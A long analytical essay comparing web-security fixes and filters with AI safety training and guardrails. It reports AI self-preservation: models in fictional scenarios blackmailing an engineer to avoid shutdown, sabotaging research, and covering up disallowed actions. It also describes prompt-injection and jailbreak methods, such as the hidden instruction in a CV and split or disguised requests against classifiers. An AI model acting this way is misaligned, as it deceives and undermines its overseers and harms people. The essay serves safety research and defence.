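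Writing safer code didn't slow the developers down, either. Vander Stoep reports that changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than similar C++ changes. Developers also have to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

### The filter that Chrome removed

Google has also tried filtering XSS. In 2010 it added the XSS Auditor to Chrome. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* explains that the filter compared each page with the request that had produced it. If a script appeared in both, Chrome removed the script or blocked the page, because the site might have copied the script from the request. One common type of XSS works this way.

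But the filter couldn't tell whether the site had copied the script. If a page always contained a certain script, and a link to the page happened to include the same text, Chrome would treat this as an attack even though nothing was wrong.

Attackers could also cause such false positives on purpose. When Chrome removed only the suspicious script, an attacker could make it remove one of the page's own scripts, perhaps one the site needed for security. Google therefore switched to blocking the entire page in 2017. That made a different attack easier, in which a malicious site guessed at text in another site's page and learned from the blocking whether the guess was right. In April 2019, Chrome went back to removing scripts by default because of complaints about false positives, according to ZDNet's *Google to remove Chrome's built-in XSS protection (XSS Auditor)*.

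Meanwhile, the filter was missing real attacks. Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019) reports that Google's engineers spent three months reviewing the internal XSS bugs that had triggered the filter and found a bypass for every one. ZDNet found ten published bypasses in two minutes of searching. Sepez's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2019) listed the reasons for removing the filter, including "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." Chrome disabled the filter that August and later deleted it. Microsoft had removed Edge's filter the year before.

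News reports named the replacement as Trusted Types, a feature that brings Google's approach to the browser. Certain browser functions can turn text into running code. On a site that turns on Trusted Types, those functions accept only a special object instead of ordinary text, and the site's code has to create that object through a policy its developers write. Chrome has supported this since 2020, and MDN's *Trusted Types API* lists it as available in all the major browsers since February 2026. Firefox added it together with a built-in function for inserting HTML safely, which Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) presents as an easy substitute for the risky innerHTML.

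Trusted Types isn't a like-for-like replacement for the Auditor, which looked only for scripts copied from the request, whereas Trusted Types protects against flaws in the page's own scripts. A different feature, Content Security Policy, covers more of the attacks the Auditor was meant to stop. The site gives each of its genuine scripts a secret value that changes every time the page loads, and the browser won't run a script without it, so an injected script fails however innocent it looks. Google's *Towards native security defenses for the web ecosystem* (2020) credits the policy with mitigating more than 30 serious XSS flaws in two years. The policy didn't remove those flaws from the code, but it doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it.

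Both features require work from the site's developers. The Auditor had faults, but it gave some protection to sites whose owners had done nothing, and those sites lost that protection in 2019.

### Where the cure hasn't reached

MySQL, a popular database, has supported parameterised queries since 2004, and by 2007 some experts were calling SQL injection an "unforgivable" flaw. Yet CISA and the FBI issued their alert as late as 2024, after criminals used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to attack its customers. The campaign affected thousands of organisations. A year later, even Fortinet's firewall had a SQL injection flaw.

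MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition of a yearly ranking, puts XSS first and SQL injection second, up one place from the year before. Google had nearly eliminated both in its own frameworks, so the fix works, but many developers don't use it, or use it in most places and miss one. CISA and the FBI want manufacturers to make the safe method the default and to automatically check every proposed code change for it, which is close to what Google does.

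Old code is a large part of the problem. Kern says the cost of bringing an existing codebase into line ranges from modest, where tools can do most of the conversion, to "very significant". Android could leave its old code unconverted because a large team was still finding and fixing the flaws in it. A small company's booking system, written by a contractor who left years ago, has nobody doing that, so its flaws remain.

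Other flaws are errors of logic, where the program does what its developers wrote, but they wrote the wrong thing. Missing authorisation, meaning that a program never checks whether a user is allowed to do something, rose five places in MITRE's ranking to fourth. A framework can help by sending every request through an access check before the application handles it, but someone still has to write the rules. If a hospital wants nurses to see only the records of patients on their own ward, and a developer writes a rule that lets them see every patient's, the framework will enforce the developer's rule. Compilers and firewalls can't catch this mistake either, because they have no information about what the hospital wanted.

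### More flaws than people can fix

In 2026 AI made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

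Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a VulnCheck review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

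The ledger listed 37,966 findings, but comparing 217 with that total would be unfair because most of the findings are candidates that no human has confirmed. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000, and it called human validation the bottleneck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. It is fairer to compare 217 with the 4,866 flaws that maintainers had heard about but not yet fixed, and 217 is still low by that comparison.

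Some of those reports may not deserve a fix. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service weren't vulnerabilities, and each decision took up a maintainer's time. Anthropic, however, says that maintainers used to get mostly junk reports from AI but now get high-quality ones.

A backlog like this makes temporary filters more valuable, but only for some flaws. Clubic reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, which would be roughly 1,400 of the year's 100,000. Firewall vendors could plausibly write virtual patches for the web-facing ones. They can't do so for flaws they haven't heard of, and Anthropic had made public only 19.4% of its findings. Publishing rules for the rest would give attackers hints about unpatched flaws, and nobody can arrange private warnings like those about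 React2Shell for thousands of flaws. Web firewalls also can't protect against the many flaws in software that web requests don't reach.

AI could also write the fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), using ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information they gave the models, and whether the models could check their work and try again. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Such a check is a small filter inside the program and has the usual weaknesses of one.

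The six flaws were chosen for their difficulty, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about routine bugs or about what AI can do now. The shortage of reviewers is harder to overcome, because somebody has to confirm that each patch works and breaks nothing. A maintainer who can't keep up with AI-written bug reports may not keep up with AI-written patches either.

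AI may be more useful for converting old code to safe languages and frameworks. The compiler can then confirm that a class of flaw is gone, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and reviewers can focus on whether the program still works as it should. This could reduce the cost that has kept source fixes out of old software. But a compiler won't catch the subtle changes in behaviour that Mierczuk and colleagues found.

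## Is safety training the equivalent of fixing a flaw?

Fixing a flaw at its source changes a program's code, and safety training changes a model's weights, so in both cases the protection is part of the system itself. If that is why source fixes have worked so well in web security, their record is a reason to prefer training a model to filtering it.

Guardrails also resemble firewalls in how they fail. A firewall fails when it interprets a request differently from the application behind it, and a guardrail runs the same risk because it has to judge what a prompt will mean to a different model. For example, a guardrail may miss a harmful request written in a language it handles poorly. But the main model has to understand the request to give any useful help with it, and safety training acts on that same understanding, so there is no second interpretation to conflict with it.

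Models do seem to carry the information needed to recognize their own harmful answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal activity of models partway through harmful answers and found that the further an answer had gone, the more easily a simple classifier could tell it from a harmless one. The signal was clear mainly at a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted into the answer. It was much weaker in the words of the answer itself. This is good evidence that a model can detect harm, but it may keep writing anyway. Training has to make the model stop when it detects harm, and the case for training depends on how reliably it does so.

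### Probabilities in place of guarantees

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

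Safety training makes refusals more probable and harmful answers less so. It doesn't make harmful answers impossible. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability *p*, and an attacker tries it *n* times independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt to get past a model's safety training has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. SQL injection has no chance of working against a parameterised query, however many times the attacker tries.

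This isn't a strong objection on its own. People trust long encryption keys even though an attacker could in theory guess one, because the probability is tiny and mathematicians can estimate it. If training pushed *p* that low for every prompt, the lack of a formal guarantee would hardly matter. But developers can only measure *p* on prompts that somebody has thought to try, and attackers look for prompts that nobody has tried.

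### Instructions and data

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection's close resemblance to SQL injection is dangerous, though it makes prompt injection look like the best candidate for a fix at the source. In SQL, the database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a parameterised query can keep the two apart. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

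David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter's request and the candidate's line reach the model as parts of one sequence, and the model may follow either. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give the recruiter priority, or try to detect such lines. David C argues that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

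Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting for them. Developers can normally fix the flaw that allows this. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that their owners can reduce the risk but shouldn't expect to eliminate it. Where the remaining risk is too high, David C advises against using a model.

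This argument is about how current models work, and David C says only that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix. Someone could conceivably build a model with a separate channel for data. Even then, an assistant would need to follow some of the instructions in that data, whereas a database never needs to follow instructions in a customer's name. An assistant that treated all email as inert data would be safe but not very useful. A user who asks it to deal with the morning's email wants it to act on the message that moves a meeting to Thursday and ignore the one that asks for the company's passwords, even though both are requests from outsiders.

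A firm boundary also wouldn't stop jailbreaks, because the user is entitled to give instructions and the model has to judge a request's purpose as well as its source.

David C's recommendation that comes closest to a source fix applies outside the model. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A system that reads strangers' CVs then cannot send email or open personnel files, even if a CV confuses it. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds against attacks that nobody has seen. The hidden line in a CV can still corrupt the score, though, because the system must still be able to produce one.

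### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI has put a good deal of work into one of the approaches on David C's list, training models to give some instructions priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define an order of trust: the system message from the model's provider comes first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and finally the output of tools such as web searches. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers and *C*ᵢ the set that the *i*-th role's instructions allow. Working down from the most trusted role,

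*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so the model should disregard the user's request. This rule is as clearly defined as Kern's invariant for SQL. However, Google's tools block the build of any program that breaks the invariant, while a model has to learn its rule from examples.

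To produce the examples, an attacking model without safeguards wrote messages meant to make the current version of GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them on it, and revised them. A short Python program then checked whether each answer had obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. The tasks were deliberately trivial, such as keeping a PIN secret or including the word "kiwi", so that the model could fail only by obeying the wrong party and would have no human or AI judge it could learn to fool.

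Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. That last result is the most impressive, because the model became better at refusing harmful requests after training on tasks involving PINs and kiwis. Guo and colleagues had left jailbreaks out of the training data because a Python program can't grade them.

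This training still separates data from commands far less reliably than a parameterised query does. The trained model got the top score on OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, but people who could adapt their attacks still broke the instruction ranking about one time in eight. A database library that kept data separate from commands only 88% of the time would count as broken. Training made no difference on conflicts between the system message and the developer, where the score stayed at 86%.

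### When there is no bug to remove

A developer can stop a login form from running SQL that customers type without taking away anything they need. Most of an AI model's dangerous abilities, however, also have legitimate uses. Project Glasswing's partners repair their own software with the same skill that an attacker would use to find a flaw in a bank's, and a toxicologist may ask the same question as a poisoner, word for word.

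In such cases the developer is writing a rule about who may use an ability and for what, rather than removing a flaw, and the model usually can't check who is asking. This is more like the hospital's rule about patient records than like SQL injection, and software engineers have no general cure for problems like the hospital's either.

Developers could try to delete knowledge that has few honest uses. Researchers call this unlearning, and it would be the closest equivalent to removing vulnerable code from a program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. The methods that generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes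 a model's behaviour in response to a certain kind of input.

Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also studies a more radical approach, which confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules of a model from the start. The developer can then switch a module on for some users and off for others. If the separation holds, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge from a model with the module off. But the developer still has to decide who gets the module, and anyone who gets it has the full capability.

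### Refusals a few words deep

Even where a refusal is plainly right, training may produce it only superficially. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each in a raw and a safety-trained version. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions. The raw Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% and the raw Gemma to 85.4%.

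Then they made the raw models begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as those of the trained versions. The raw models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary writing in their original training text that such an apology leads to a refusal. Safety training could therefore get nearly all of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

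To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and raw models token by token. The usual measure of how far two probability distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*v*) log [P(*v*) / Q(*v*)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*, P is the trained model's distribution and Q the raw model's. It is zero when the two agree. On harmful answers, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model behaved much like the raw one. The rate of harmful completions went from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the answer's beginning. The same shallowness helps explain why a little further training can undo a model's refusals.

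Qi and colleagues traced the problem to how the training worked. People who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then stop halfway, so the model has no examples of recovering from a harmful beginning. Reward-based training gives it little practice at this either, because a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning. These models had in effect learned a small filter at the start of the answer, and an attacker who got past it met little resistance.

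Their remedy was to add the missing examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This made the models more robust against several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the effect last further into an answer by training in stages. It measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, as it mostly had in the 2024 models, average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.

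A bigger change was training models to reason about safety before they answer. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) credits Guan and colleagues (2024) with the first such method, deliberative alignment. A capable model receives a prompt and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer removes the rules from the prompts, discards the bad examples and trains a model on the rest, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them.

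Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teacher models and six small student models. The students learned to reason about safety but still sometimes gave unsafe answers. When the researchers gave a student the same prompt eight times, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. Whether a user got harmful help was therefore partly luck, and an attacker can keep retrying the same prompt.

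The unsafe answers also came from old behaviour that training had not removed. The student's internal activity was closer to that of the original, untrained model when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. Choosing whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge also fell, by 7.6% and 11.4%. These students were much smaller than commercial models and learned from other models' reasoning, so the leftover behaviour may be weaker in a leading lab's own products.

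### Teaching the reasons

The remaining threat is a model that misbehaves without an attacker, and training has had some of its best results against this threat. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why models did this and which training would stop it.

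Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three test scenarios. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which tempts it to blackmail him. The other two tempt it to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of tool use. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its initial training, including a lot of science fiction about AI. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

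Researchers first tried the obvious fix. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to those in the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did the right thing. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used answers to the same kind of scenario that also explained the ethics of the choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of this material, it was about 1%.

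The researchers then tried "difficult advice" data, in which a user, rather than the model, faces a dilemma and asks for help. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens of this data did as well as the 85 million tokens of imitation tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

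The two kinds of training differed most outside the test. The model trained on advice did best overall in a broader automated audit, while training on imitations of the test did not improve results on audits of other behaviour. Anthropic had already seen this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on such imitations. That model had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

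Training on the test is therefore a virtual patch written into the weights. It blocks the known case but leaves the underlying problem. It also makes the test uninformative, because a model that has practised on blackmail scenarios will pass them whether or not it has improved in general. Training on reasons comes closer to repairing a whole class of flaw. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training.

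It is unclear how far the good result extends. The experiments used older and mostly smaller Claude models, Anthropic was testing its own products, and no one was attacking the models. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. They also found that models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so the training hadn't fully worked.

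Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

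The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, which produced a drop from 22% to 15%, is a good example of what Lindsey describes, and they found something better only after trying many kinds of data. Until a developer has tested new safety training on cases unlike the training data, Lindsey's statement is the safer guide to what to expect from it.

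### Four defences compared

| | Source fix | Safety training | Firewall | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** | Complete for one class of flaw, wherever the code applies it | None; makes harm less probable | None, except where legitimate input has a fixed format | None; depends on a classifier's judgement |
| **New attacks** | Stops unseen attacks of the same class | Sometimes carries over, depending heavily on the training data | Stops those that resemble known attacks | Can catch rewordings that a fixed rule would miss |
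| **Speed of update** | Quick to write for one flaw, slow to reach every installation | Quick to try, slower to check and release | Minutes to hours | Doesn't require changing the main model |
| **Cost to honest users** | Very little once in place | Needless refusals, some loss of quality | False positives, delay, occasional outages | False positives, delay |

Safety training belongs with the filters on the first two rows of the table. An AI developer is largely choosing between a learned judgement inside the main model and one outside it. The advantage of putting it inside is that the same model judges the input and responds to it. Both approaches still have to recognise an attack, unlike a parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by keeping input separate from the command.

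The gap in speed between retraining a model and updating a filter may be narrowing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design training fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. The best fixes also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), leaves "well-characterized" out of its title, but the qualification matters because the agents needed public benchmarks to aim at, and a new jailbreak won't have one at first.

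A developer also can't release a retrained model as casually as a firewall rule, because training a model on one problem can disrupt its other behaviour. *ThinkSafe* (2026) notes that training a model to reason better can weaken its earlier safety training. This may go unnoticed until somebody tests the model, whereas people usually notice a bad firewall rule because it blocks traffic.

Honest users such as O'Brien lose nothing when the login form gets a parameterised query. GPT-5-Mini's users would have lost a little from the training that taught it to rank instructions. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%, while its science and mathematics scores held steady. To discourage needless refusals, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests worded to look forbidden, such as a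 question about a password that the system message had said wasn't confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. The model's score on such tasks rose from 79% to 100%, though its score on a separate test of needless refusals slipped from 91% to 90%.

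## How well do AI guardrails hold up under attack?

If safety training and guardrails are both learned judgements, one way to compare them is to attack both and count how many attacks succeed. Anthropic has published detailed numbers in two papers on guardrails it calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version, and Cunningham and colleagues described the second a year later. Both versions guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and leave other subjects to other safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own product in both papers, though it paid outsiders to attack it.

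### From a written list to a classifier

Unlike a firewall rule, which needs a pattern, a classifier needs many training examples. Real conversations about making nerve gas are scarce, so Anthropic had AI write the training examples.

The work starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of allowed and forbidden content. (Anthropic also uses the word for a different document, its statement of how Claude should behave.) The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes questions on every item, then harmful and harmless answers to them. This model has no safety training, because a model that had learned to refuse would not write the harmful answers.

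Software then translates the examples into other languages, rewords them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the training data includes forbidden requests in many forms. Another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless conversations and trains two language models on the result as classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The classifiers became harder to evade as Anthropic made them larger and trained them on more data, altered in more ways.

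The list includes allowed content to prevent false positives. A classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to treat any mention of a chemical as dangerous. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

The classifier that reads answers has an awkward job, because the user sees the text as the model produces it. After each token it has to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can't take back what is already on the screen. If *s*ₜ is its score after token *t*, the system cuts the answer off as soon as

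max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ) > threshold

Because a single high score is enough to trigger the classifier, the researchers trained it on the highest score so far, or running maximum. They phased this in gradually because training on it from the start could be unstable.

### The same attacks against both layers

Sharma and colleagues tested several set-ups on a sample of the prompts that red-teamers had written. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with safety training did so for about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

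The 16% success rate looks low for a model with no protection, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so the answers often lacked the forbidden detail. The relative reductions are more informative. Safety training stopped about one in eight of the successful attacks, and the two classifiers stopped 96% of the rest.

Another test gave much the same picture. This time the researchers assembled jailbreaks automatically, aimed them at chemical weapons, and threw out any that failed against a model with no safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training stopped only 14% of those that remained. With a newer pair of classifiers in place, more than 95% failed, even though the 5,681 test prompts used techniques that were absent from the classifiers' training data. (It's a coincidence that 14% appears in both tests. It was the share of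 attacks that got past safety training in the first and the share that training stopped in the second.)

This is strong evidence that a filter can contribute much more than training to stopping users who want help with weapons. But the model dates from 2024 and did not reason before answering, so it had not been trained to think through its safety rules first. The reported results also don't include a test of the two classifiers around a model with no safety training, which would show directly whether filters can replace that training. The model's own refusals may have contributed to the 0.5% result.

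### 183 people and ten questions

Because real attackers adapt, Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system worked, and each had to get answers to the same ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a margin of error from 3,242 to 7,417.

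Nobody got all ten answers with one jailbreak, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count. Nine of the 113 reports included more than six such answers. When answers needed full detail to count, no report included more than five, and the best red-teamer got six by combining several reports.

One reported attack that seemed completely successful depended on a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers reasonably don't count this as a failure of the classifier, but a real attacker could still have exploited the bug.

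In the best reports, red-teamers mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they sounded innocent, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. Many of these answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggest.

If building a weapon takes *N* steps and an attacker gets a full answer on each with probability 0.6, the chance of getting full answers on every step is 0.6^*N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model that also allows for partial answers, and conclude that the classifiers could reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude on long projects. Their estimate assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that an attacker who is stuck on one can't find the answer elsewhere, such as in a library. They present it only as an illustration, and it should be treated as one.

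The bigger problem with the result is that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and few people would use a chatbot that turned down nearly half of their requests. The newer classifiers were far more practical. On a sample of 5,000 conversations, they added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations, and they raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 2025 paper reports that the prototype survived thousands of hours of attack by human red-teamers, but they did not attack the newer classifiers.

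Cunningham and colleagues later tested the two-classifier design with its thresholds at the practical setting, which gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. In 695,000 attempts, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. Four of them got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. The two rounds aren't strictly comparable, because the questions had changed and there were many more attempts. Even so, the 44% refusal rate in the first round probably contributed a good deal to the absence of universal jailbreaks.

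### Reading the answer next to the question

The attacks that got through were mostly of two kinds. In one, the attacker split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and left the model to put them back together. In the other, the model disguised its answer, sometimes so well that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Both resemble the parsing discrepancies that defeat firewalls. The model worked with the whole conversation, while one classifier read only the prompt and the other only the answer. (Both kinds of attack also tended to make the model less capable, by widely varying amounts.)

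An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes its answer, it checks each new batch of tokens together with everything that came before. The pieces of a split request become easier to spot once the model begins to assemble them, and a strange answer looks more suspicious alongside the instruction that produced it.

The existing prompt classifier worked well when it was also given the model's answers, so the researchers didn't need to train a new one. This used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of separate prompt and answer classifiers, because a larger model now had to read every answer. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, or 0.00885 per thousand, compared with 0.01871 per thousand for the earlier pair. One of the two was a universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

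### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all conversations are harmless, so running a sizeable classifier over every one of them is wasteful. In a two-stage cascade, a smaller classifier checks everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a larger one. If the small classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the large one costs *c*₂, and the small one passes on a share *f*, the average cost is

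*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average compute was about 0.43 × *c*₂, where *c*₂ is the compute used by the second classifier. The first stage can over-flag because its false alarms only lead to a second check. Its misses are more serious because they never reach the second stage. With newer, more efficient models as well, the whole cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

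The cascade held up about equally well. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, or 0.00878 per thousand, and no single jailbreak got fully detailed answers to every question. However, according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This matters more than the exact vulnerability rate, because a bounty programme measures only what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and a state weapons programme could hire better people for longer.

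The last component is the activation probe. As the main model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

*ψ*ₜ stands for all those numbers at token *t*, and *W* and *b* are set during training. The model has to calculate *ψ*ₜ anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

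Training a probe is less simple than running one. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Imagine a conversation that discusses gardening for nine paragraphs and turns to nerve agents in the tenth. Its label is "harmful", and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of gardening. Cunningham and colleagues got round this by giving each token a weight in training,

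*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ᵤ)

where *z̄*ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and the sum runs over all the tokens *u* in the exchange. Tokens that already look harmful dominate, so the gardening counts for very little. The averaging stops one odd word from setting off the alarm.

On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so an attack that fooled one was less likely to fool the other, which is what layered defences depend on.

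A probe is an unusual external filter because it uses the main model's own interpretation of the text. If the model interprets a disguised request correctly, the disguise may do little to hide it from the probe. But running a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company like Cloudflare can't sell one that works with any developer's model.

In the final system, a probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system combines their scores in a 55:45 ratio. The four designs compare as follows.

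| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

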